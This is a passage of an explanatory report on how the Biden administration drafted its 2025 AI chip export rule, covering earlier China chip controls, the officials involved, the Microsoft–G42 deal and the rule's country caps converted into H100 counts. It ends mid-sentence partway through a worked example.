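# How the Biden administration drafted the AI diffusion export rule

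## The earlier chip controls and the officials behind the new rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to almost any country and limited how much computing power most countries could buy. The Biden administration released it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

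The controlled chips are processors such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The US government had restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Those earlier controls supplied the diffusion rule's measure of chip power, its grouping of countries and its claim of legal authority over chips made abroad, and several of the officials behind them were also behind the new rule.

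### How an export licence works

An export control requires an exporter to get the government's permission before sending a certain good to a certain place or buyer. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, gives that permission by issuing a licence. According to Nury Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, BIS has traditionally given sensitive goods classification numbers on its Commerce Control List and separately listed foreign organisations of concern. An exporter checks the number, the destination and the customer, and applies for a licence if the combination requires one.

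The review policy that BIS attaches to a destination determines how hard the licence is to get. BIS grants an application under a "presumption of approval" unless officials find a reason to refuse it, and rejects one under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant can show why it should be approved. BIS can also write licence exceptions, which exempt some shipments from needing an application. A licence requirement can therefore be anything from paperwork to a near ban. The diffusion rule used the whole range, with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap and a presumption of denial after that.

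The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS control exports on national security and foreign policy grounds. The Act also states that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing, a passage BIS quoted near the start of the diffusion rule. Both supporters and opponents of chip controls can cite this passage, since a control that keeps chips from an adversary may also reduce the sales that fund American firms' research.

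A second legal device, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world if their production relied on American technology. It matters just as much as the first because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that Nvidia designs. The Wire China, a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traced its use to the first Trump administration's campaign against the Chinese company Huawei. The administration put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019, but suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which allowed Commerce to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling to Huawei. The Biden administration later applied the rule to a whole country. In the diffusion rule it went further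 and claimed jurisdiction over some AI models trained abroad, on the ground that they were trained on chips made with US technology.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of high-performance chips and chipmaking machines to China, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. It had already told Nvidia in August that the company needed licences to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China.

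The 2022 rule defined a controlled chip by two properties: how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip had to exceed both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections, and went on selling. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS from April 2022, later conceded that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right." He said this in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, the transcript of a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. (The talk took place on 14 January 2025, the day after the diffusion rule came out; the transcript misprints the year as 2024.)

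In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) stopped using connection speed as a criterion and adopted a single measure, total processing performance (TPP). Roughly, TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 calculates at the same speed, so it has the same TPP. BIS set the main limit at 4,800, which put both chips under the controls.

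It added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fell under the strictest control if its density reached 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each under the limit, into a machine as powerful as one built from forbidden chips.

The geographic change of 2023 bears more directly on the diffusion rule. BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to three of its standing country groups, minus close partners. This added more than 40 countries besides China, including all those under a US arms embargo and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS said that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, and that it wanted to close routes through third countries, above all those with commercial and research ties to Chinese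 AI. Licence applications for embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, while those for the other countries got a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

Thus, 15 months before the diffusion rule, BIS already required licenses for chip exports to countries that were not themselves the target. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the weakness of this approach. They expect smuggling, which has since appeared in Southeast Asian countries outside the 2023 list, to move again each time Washington adds another region. A worldwide requirement is one way to avoid this problem.

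In December 2024, BIS issued its last large rule before the diffusion rule. It limited China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment. Estevez presented all four rules as a single line of policy against the military use of AI. He said each new rule responded to either a mistake in the last one or a Chinese workaround. By his account, the January 2025 rule added a focus on data centres around the world and on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and that a thief could copy.

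### Who did what

The push for the earlier controls came from the White House, where Jake Sullivan, as National Security Advisor, ran the National Security Council (NSC), the staff that coordinates security policy among departments. A history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which draws on interviews with former officials, describes the NSC's technology directorate as the central driver. Its senior director, Tarun Chhabra, came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where he and colleagues had argued for tighter control of the flow of chips and chipmaking tools to China before they joined the Biden administration. By the summer of 2021 the directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the NSC's Principals Committee approved.

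That directorate's reasoning explains much about the later rule. Its staff assumed that AI capability grows with computing power and that a small restriction early on would have large effects later. They also believed that enough older chips could soon do the work of new ones. Keeping China a generation or two behind was therefore no longer enough, and in September 2022 Sullivan said publicly that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." The number of chips in one place also mattered, not only their quality. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the strategy therefore required preventing the "diffusion" of large data centres beyond US or allied control, and one former official likened the idea to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers." The history presents this as part of the administration's general strategy and does not tie it to the drafting of the 2025 rule,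 but the rule had the same aim.

Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the 2022 policy and that he got the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. But the NSC could not issue regulations itself. Commerce held that legal power, so every control had to go through Secretary Gina Raimondo and BIS.

Raimondo recruited Estevez, who had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, to run the bureau. Under him, Thea Kendler was assistant secretary for export administration, the side of BIS responsible for rules and licences. She presented the October 2023 package to the public. WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* gives the risk of diversion, in which legally exported goods are passed on to a forbidden buyer, as the reason for extending the equipment controls to more countries. Her part in the diffusion rule is harder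 to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 13 January 2025, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, carries a statement from Matthew Borman as acting assistant secretary in her place.

Estevez gave the best account of how the two institutions worked together. In his CSIS talk, he described spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with Raimondo and Sullivan discussing the details of a technical parameter, and wondering whether Sullivan ought to be doing something else. He told the story to show how important export controls had become during his tenure. He mentioned only "some export control rule", so it may not have been the diffusion rule, but the story does show that cabinet-level officials discussed numerical limits.

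He openly acknowledged the limits of his bureau, which would have to run the worldwide licensing rule. Almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor, so they learned from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the Commerce office that was subsidising chip factories. Apart from money for a separate office, his budget had been roughly flat since 2010, while the number of licence applications had at least doubled.

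Few of the people who worked on the diffusion rule have been identified. The Wire China names Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official, as one of them. It credits Saif Khan, another CSET researcher who joined the administration, with helping to design "the Biden controls", which may or may not include this rule. The rule's text lists four BIS employees as contacts for questions. One of them, Aaron Amundson, was also the contact for the October 2023 chip rule, when he directed the bureau's Information Technology Controls Division. A contact is not necessarily an author, but the overlap suggests that the same office handled both rules. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), written for the law firm's clients, attributes the rule to "a broad interagency process" but does not identify the participants.

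### Where Commerce and the White House differed

In 2021 and 2022, officials agreed that some controls on China were necessary but argued for more than a year over how far to go. The Carnegie Endowment places the NSC and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on one side, and Commerce, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury on the other. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up regardless and that cutting it off would push it to build its own industry. They preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. The NSC replied that Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers and that continued sales would help the Chinese military develop AI sooner. Raimondo leaned towards the Treasury's view. Biden sided with the NSC, but the dispute delayed the controls and made the first round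 more cautious.

The argument resumed in 2023 over what should replace the faulty limit, and four former officials told The Wire China that it went on for months. According to a single unnamed source, Commerce, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea. The October 2023 rule banned the A800.

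This quarrel does not show that the White House wanted wide controls in the diffusion rule and Commerce narrow ones. According to the same account, Raimondo favoured the geographic expansion of 2023 and other tightening measures. She disagreed with the White House about how good a chip China could buy, but she might well have agreed with it about how many chips other countries could buy, which was the diffusion rule's main concern. The officials' statements in the press release of 13 January differ in emphasis. Sullivan stressed keeping the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries, while Raimondo spoke of allies' wish to share in the benefits and of not stifling innovation. But this difference is weak evidence of a dispute, because press offices prepare such statements to present a common front.

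In December 2024, in the last weeks of the drafting, Raimondo made her best-known remark on the subject, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." When a questioner at CSIS asked whether she was calling her own bureau's strategy foolish, Estevez replied that her point had been the value of public money for American chipmaking, and that BIS had no stronger advocate for its funding. He was defending his boss, but other evidence fits his reading. Also in December, at the Reagan National Defense Forum, Raimondo spoke of the need to ensure that China could not simply buy restricted goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. Estevez said that export controls would not stop China from developing AI models, and compared his work to throwing garbage cans behind him while running down an alley. On this view, slowing China gives the country that imposes the controls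 time, which it has to use. Raimondo's remark concerned policy towards China in general, and neither she nor Estevez applied it to the diffusion rule.

Horowitz is the only participant who has described the problem the rule's drafters faced, which he presented as a trade-off. He told The Wire China that having more American technology in the world makes it likelier that some of it reaches China, but that tighter restrictions leave more room for Chinese companies to fill. By his account, both parties in Washington saw diversion to China as the bigger danger at the end of 2024.

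## Chip diversion to China and data centres in the Gulf

Diversion was one of four dangers that officials saw in 2024 as data centres full of American chips went up around the world. Smugglers could take chips into China through third countries. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Spies could copy model weights from a foreign data centre. Finally, a country that was not a close ally could come to host some of the world's largest AI clusters, which worried officials even if nothing leaked to China.

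These dangers call for different remedies. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre will notice if any are missing, but they won't notice a customer who logs in from Beijing. Neither counting chips nor checking customers limits how large the data centre grows. All four dangers were present in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the long negotiation over chips for its leading AI company, G42, became the best-known test of the existing licensing system.

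### Smuggling

By the autumn of 2024, suspicions of chip diversion centred on the Gulf. The Wire China reports growing fears in Washington that China was buying chips through the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In CSET's newsletter that October, Friedland (2024) wrote that policymakers were increasingly concerned that some chips bound for the Middle East were really going to China, but he did not say how many or cite a specific case.

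Diverted chips were hard to count because BIS did not know where the chips were, according to Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the think tank RAND. He said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded after the rule came out, that the bureau had little capacity for enforcement and no list of the world's data centres to check against. In October 2023 it had asked companies for other ways to prevent diversion, such as controls built into the chips themselves, and got a lukewarm response. Goodrich concluded that only a licensing scheme of this kind could show the government where the chips went. He treats the lack of good numbers as a reason for the rule, but it also weakens the case for it, since officials who cannot measure diversion will struggle to show that a worldwide licence requirement is proportionate.

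Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The Wire China contrasts this with growing evidence that smugglers were getting chips into China. It also quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, who published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025. Hammond said Nvidia contacted him within an hour to ask for a meeting, and he came away thinking that only someone "totally uninformed" could believe the company's account. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) also treats smuggling as an established fact, and as a sign of how short of chips China was.

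### Rented chips, stolen weights and very large clusters

A Chinese company can use an AI chip remotely while the chip stays where its exporter sent it. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said on the same podcast that AI chips differ from missiles because a buyer can use them from another continent without possessing them. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

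Those are an industry analyst's estimates, and Patel did not explain on the podcast how he made them. In Goodrich's example from Malaysia, YTL Power announced one data-centre project with Nvidia and another with GDS, a Chinese operator, on neighbouring sites. Placing a Chinese company next to a large group of Nvidia chips is suggestive, but it does not show that GDS used them. The example does show a gap in the law, because the licence requirement of October 2023 did not cover Malaysia.

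If China stole the weights of a leading AI model, it could run the model without the enormous amount of computing power needed to train it. AI companies still have good reasons to put their weights in foreign data centres, because the service responds faster when it runs near its users and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders.

It is unclear how much a data centre's location adds to this risk. Four researchers, including Heim, visited the UAE in October 2024 and wrote CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. (The Emirati government paid the travel costs of some of the delegation, though not RAND's, and had no say in the text.) They toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft, where security looked like ordinary US commercial practice. But *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* also cited a RAND analysis which found that no AI company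 or cloud provider in the United States or the UAE yet protected model weights adequately against a hostile state.

Officials had a reason to worry about very large clusters abroad that was separate from China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the means to develop and run the most capable AI, and did not want American companies moving that capacity to non-democratic states outside the alliance system. The UAE had the money and electricity to attract it. CSIS calculated that a tenth of the country's forecast surplus generating capacity in 2030 would power more than 500 megawatts of data centres, or about 300,000 H100 chips. G42 executives told visiting researchers that they thought they could build around five gigawatts inside the UAE. At the ratio of chips to power in the company's plans for Microsoft, that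 would be 2.5 to 3 million H100s. Elon Musk's Colossus, the best-known American cluster of late 2024, had 100,000. The executives were describing an ambition and gave no date for it. But leading American cloud and AI companies told the same researchers that, if licences kept coming quickly, nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive a place to build as the United States.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

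G42 is a holding company founded in 2018 and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) lists ByteDance and the genetics company BGI among G42's former Chinese connections, and Huawei had supplied servers for its data centres. Since October 2023 American companies had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, which gave Washington bargaining power.

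In late 2023, G42 began to yield to pressure over its ties to China. A company representative told CSIS that G42 sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies in November. In December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that it would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023) and told the *Financial Times* that "we cannot work with both sides."

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Raimondo asking her department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign organisations. Citing documents his committee had reviewed, he linked Xiao to a network of companies that supported the Chinese military and Chinese human rights abuses. He also warned that hardware and software from Microsoft,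 Dell and other American suppliers could pass to G42's affiliates in China.

G42's *Statement on the New York Times article* "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. The company added that its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with American partners and not to deal with Chinese companies. But G42 told CSIS that it still held stakes in three Chinese companies until late 2023, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

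Microsoft and G42 announced their agreement on 15 April 2024. Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, it binds the companies, which drafted it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft (2025), it covers guarding data centres against hackers and intruders, obeying export controls, limiting technology transfer, protecting data, using AI responsibly and checking who the customers are. Press reports cited by CSIS say the deal also forbade G42 to use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and required Microsoft's permission before G42 shared the technology with other governments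 or militaries. This made Microsoft, a private company, responsible for enforcing a US security policy day to day.

Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss the security arrangements, and the press report carried by the Deccan Herald quotes her as saying that in emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp." PYMNTS, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the US government arranged a series of meetings between Emirati investors and American technology companies, with Raimondo closely involved. Other officials also took part, and AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf, mentions visits to Abu Dhabi by the CIA director, William Burns. Raimondo had earlier wanted to let Nvidia keep selling weakened chips to China. In the Gulf she used the prospect of better chips to get a company to leave China. Both positions rest on the assumption that American chips give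 Washington influence over whoever wants to buy them.

G42's break with China may not have been complete. The company said it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. But Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The CSIS researchers thought this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. They also noted that the state-owned telecoms company e&, which owns 40 percent of the firm building Microsoft's Emirati data centres, was still working with Huawei.

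### The objections in Congress and the licences

The investment itself did not move any restricted chips. By May 2024, the companies were in early talks on a follow-up agreement that could include advanced American technology. The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024) describes the alarm among members of Congress. Gallagher, who had since left the House, now welcomed the deal.

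On 10 July 2024, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Sullivan. They acknowledged that Microsoft would restrict what it passed to G42 in the first phase, but said the second phase, the export of sensitive technology, needed much stronger safeguards. They asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any transfer, and noted that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. They also complained that the administration was rushing, without consulting Congress and without "clearly defined regulations in place." They wrote that the country needed a framework for deciding "if, when, how and with whom" to share chips and model weights.

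The administration still approved a licence to export chips to a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), published on 7 December. A third source dated the approval to September. The licence required Microsoft to keep out anyone from a country under a US arms embargo or from an organisation on the Entity List. For China, the ban covered people physically in the country and the staff of any organisation with its headquarters there. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for such people, so it dealt with remote use as well as smuggling.

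Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. If one H100 counts as three A100s, that is about 7,000 H100s. G42 was building three data centres for Microsoft with room for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, so the Biden approvals let the project begin but covered less than a tenth of what the partners were planning. The Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025.

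### Surveillance, counterintelligence and the slowdown

Two NSC officials had explained their thinking in public while the larger question was still open. On 24 June, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), Chhabra called Microsoft's replacement of Huawei "generally a positive development." He added that a company that had long used an untrusted supplier would need time to replace the equipment and the people who came with it, and to build confidence that technology would not leak.

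The moderator then asked whether, apart from diversion, the officials worried about giving such capabilities to Gulf states with poor human rights records. Chhabra called it a fair question and said Washington would have to ask how countries with "a really robust internal surveillance apparatus" might use AI to strengthen it, for instance by predicting the behaviour of particular residents or visitors. Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy, who was also responsible for counterintelligence, raised the danger to American personnel abroad as other governments adopted the technology. He stressed that he had no specific country in mind.

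Neither man mentioned a limit on chip numbers. They gave reasons for control that would apply even if leaks to China were impossible. Their remarks also suggest that the policy was unsettled. Bitar said that the government was at "the first stage of that process" and expected it to play out over months and years.

By October, officials had slowed approvals of large chip orders for the Middle East and elsewhere while they debated what to do, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Some officials had come to see the licences as leverage for wider diplomatic goals. They were also discussing a cap on sales to particular countries.

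An NSC spokesperson would not comment on those talks but pointed the reporters to a recent joint statement by the United States and the UAE. In the statement, which followed President Mohamed bin Zayed's visit to Biden in September 2024, the two governments acknowledged AI's "tremendous potential" for good, its risks and "the vital importance of safeguards." That wording commits the Emiratis to the principle that access comes with conditions, but it does not specify how many chips a licence might cover.

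### Why licensing deal by deal looked inadequate

Washington had got G42, a company in a wavering country, to drop Huawei, accept American security rules and put a Microsoft executive on its board. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the negotiations took months and frustrated most of those involved, and officials did not see how to repeat them country by country. On ChinaTalk, Heim said that Microsoft needed a licence for every shipment to a country like the UAE. BIS would have had to handle the growing number of licence applications on a nearly flat budget.

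The system was also unpopular outside the administration, but its critics wanted different changes. Smith called for "clarity and consistency" in September 2024, according to Axios. An Emirati official told CSIS that the rules were clear for individual companies but not for the country, so his government hesitated to cut more ties with China without knowing what it would get in return. Another objected that the UAE was in the same country group as Yemen and Pakistan. A G42 executive said that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules, and wanted Washington to apply one standard worldwide. McCaul and Moolenaar also wanted fixed rules, but to make such exports harder.

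Even with faster processing, an official reviewing a single shipment could judge the buyer and the safeguards but had no obvious point at which to say that a country had enough chips. If the aim was to keep most of the world's AI computing power in allied hands, someone also had to track how many chips each country was getting in total. The partners' plans were already spreading beyond the Emirates. In May 2024 Microsoft joined a G42 project in Kenya for a data centre that was to start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt.

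Officials had alternatives to a standing system of limits. One G42 executive told CSIS he would accept an "N-1" policy, under which the United States would keep each new generation of chips to itself for perhaps six months before allowing exports. This would be simple to administer and would preserve a US lead in chip quality. But it would do little to limit the size of foreign clusters, since a buyer could make up for slightly older chips by installing more. In September 2024 BIS chose to begin with advance vetting of data-centre operators.

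### Would refused buyers turn to China?

The main argument against making Gulf buyers wait was that Huawei would use the delay to win them over. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting the slow approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials, and noted that it was a top sponsor of Dubai's big technology fair that October. Chinese officials and companies were reportedly citing the delays as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. Microsoft also argued that moving quickly would benefit Washington, because once the UAE's data and software ran on an American cloud, switching would become too costly. The CSIS researchers were sceptical, since large AI companies already spread their work over several clouds and G42 was designing its systems to run on different makers' chips, although the alternative suppliers it had lined up, Cerebras and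 Qualcomm, are both American.

This argument divided the administration. According to Bloomberg's sources, some officials feared losing customers to China, while others thought that danger was distant and wanted to use America's strong position while it lasted. The second group had the better evidence in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of their case, Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and China was still smuggling in foreign chips to meet its own needs. A Gulf state that chose not to buy from Nvidia would have found no other supplier able to fill a large order.

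The officials who relied on that advantage knew it could shrink. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to break with China in AI because they believed the United States was ahead. The UAE had already chosen Chinese suppliers for its 5G networks. One Emirati official conceded that Chinese AI technology was inferior, but said his country had to get advanced technology from somewhere.

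## Choosing the controls and setting the limits

The administration already licensed individual shipments. Between September 2024 and January 2025, it also began vetting data-centre operators in advance, then decided to limit how many chips most countries could buy. The final rule kept all three methods and added a control on model weights.

### Vetting data centres in advance

On 30 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its validated end user (VEU) programme to data centres. The programme already let approved companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The bureau's new rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), offered similar treatment to data-centre operators in countries where exporters needed a licence for AI chips, except countries under a US arms embargo. Reuters' *US sets new rule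 that could spur AI chips* (2024) cites a US official who expected most applicants to come from places such as the Middle East.

The Bureau of Industry and Security left the decisions to a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, chaired by Commerce. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), applicants might have to give details of their customers and security, and the host government had to give the United States assurances about the technology. Washington had worked out similar terms for Microsoft and G42 over many months, and the program created a standing procedure for such terms.

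The programme reduced the number of licences but left two gaps. It applied only where exporters already needed a licence, so it did nothing about Malaysia. It also judged operators one at a time, so it set no limit on a country's total.

### From a Gulf cap to a worldwide one

A country cap would set such a limit, and by mid-October officials were discussing one. Bloomberg's report of 15 October, carried by The Edge Malaysia, described the talks as early and fluid but said the idea had gained support in recent weeks. Officials were thinking mainly of the Gulf states, which wanted large data centres and could pay for them. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a cap is appealing for enforcement because even if BIS cannot police every data centre, it can at least reduce the surplus of chips that might reach China.

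The report also listed difficulties: Biden had only months left in office, a cap would be hard to enforce, and it would strain relations with governments that wanted their own AI systems. Officials also still disagreed over whether to set strict limits or keep foreign customers, as they did over the Gulf licences.

Two months later the plan reached far beyond the Gulf. On 19 December Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, published *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, an attack on a draft of more than 200 pages. According to Glueck (2024), the draft set quotas for every country outside a favoured list of 20.

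In the final text, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified extending the licence requirement worldwide much as it had justified adding 40 countries in 2023, by pointing to Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries. It added that a worldwide requirement would let it see where the chips were going.

### Three groups of countries

The final rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then treats countries in three ways.

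The **close partners** were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A licence exception let companies based there buy as many chips as they liked. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models, so the White House slightly overstated the case when it said that "no restrictions" applied to these sales. The exception did not cover local branches of companies with headquarters elsewhere, so an Emirati company could not qualify by opening an office in Dublin.

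**Embargoed countries.** For China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, the existing presumption of denial stayed in place.

The remaining countries ranged from India, Israel and Switzerland to the UAE and Yemen. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap, then apply a "policy of denial". All got the same cap, so India was allowed no more than Switzerland. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent. But Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that the rule offered no way to move into the group of close partners.

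Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the cap. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive a limited amount of computing power each calendar year, provided it bought directly from the exporter and counted its whole corporate group's purchases toward the limit. The White House said that the great majority of chip orders were this small, many of them from universities and hospitals. The drafters used the exception to address the fear that a worldwide licence requirement would overwhelm BIS with applications, and the bureau estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions. But the exception did not limit the number of small buyers in a country.

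The exception relaxed controls for buyers in the Gulf, where every advanced chip had needed a licence since 2023, but the rule imposed limits on buyers in Malaysia and Switzerland, who had previously faced none.

### Converting the limits into chips

The rule states its limits in TPP, the measure that BIS adopted in 2023. CSIS's conversions imply a TPP of about 15,830 for Nvidia's H100, or roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second times 16. Dividing the limits by that rating gives the number of chips:

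- Small-order exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 1,700 H100s
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 in total | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap doubled by a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National VEU, per company per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
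| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The drafters seem to have arrived at such odd figures by choosing a number of H100s and multiplying it by 15,825. The first limit for national VEUs, a status explained below, is 633,000,000, which is exactly 40,000 × 15,825. Every later limit is also a round number of chips times 15,825.

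BIS said it had studied the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and set the national VEU limits about 12 months behind them. The limit for late 2025 fits that lag, since Musk's Colossus had 100,000 H100s in late 2024. The limit for the end of 2027 fits less well, because it is less than a fifth higher than the limit a year earlier. BIS wrote in the rule that leading developers were increasing their scale "by several multiples each year". If developers had kept growing at that pace, the gap would have widened well beyond a year.

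The rule gives no similar derivation for the country cap. It says that the cap would reduce the risk of diversion and encourage companies to apply for VEU status. Only a tight cap could encourage applications, because a company that could get all the chips it wanted under ordinary licences would have had little reason to accept VEU inspections.

CSIS objected that the cap would allow fewer chips as chips improved. By its calculation, 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s have the same computing power as about 22,000 of its B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The permitted computing power would stay the same, but it would shrink each year relative to that of unrestricted buyers as they installed newer chips. Buyers could get around the cap by using weaker chips. According to Rhodium Group, chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards it.

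### Universal and national validated end users

Companies that wanted more than the cap allowed had to be vetted, and the final rule split the data-centre VEU programme in two for this purpose.

A company based in the United States or a close partner could apply for universal status, which covered data centres in any country that was not embargoed. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the close partners, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. CSIS, citing data from SemiAnalysis, reported that the industry as a whole already met these proportions. Some companies did not expect to meet them. Oracle was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably exceed the 7 percent limit. That plan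 is relevant to the criticism of the rule by Oracle's Glueck.

National status was open to companies based anywhere except the embargoed countries. It covered one country at a time, under the limits in the table.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that chips sent to either kind of VEU did not count towards the country cap. The cap therefore applied only to unvetted buyers, and the rule did not limit the total number of chips in a country. Three national VEUs in the UAE could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to any held there by Microsoft and other universal VEUs.

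This partly satisfied both camps from October. Officials who wanted strict limits got a low cap on sales to unvetted buyers, and those who feared losing customers got a way for companies that accepted American terms to buy very large numbers of chips.

### A 100,000-chip site in the UAE

Suppose a company wanted to install 100,000 H100s at one site in the UAE, slightly more than Microsoft and G42 were planning across three data centres. At 15,825 TPP per chip, the site would need 1,582,500,000 TPP.

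The small-order exception would cover less than 2 percent of the site's chips in a year. Under ordinary licences, the country cap would cover about half of them and leave nothing for any other unvetted buyer in the UAE until the end of 2027. If the Emirati government reached an agreement with Washington, the cap would double to 1,580,000,000 TPP, but this one site would use all of it and still be about 160 chips short.

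An Emirati owner such as G42 would do better as a national VEU. It could install 40,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 and 20,000 more in each following quarter, reaching exactly 100,000 in the last quarter of the year. In return it would have to

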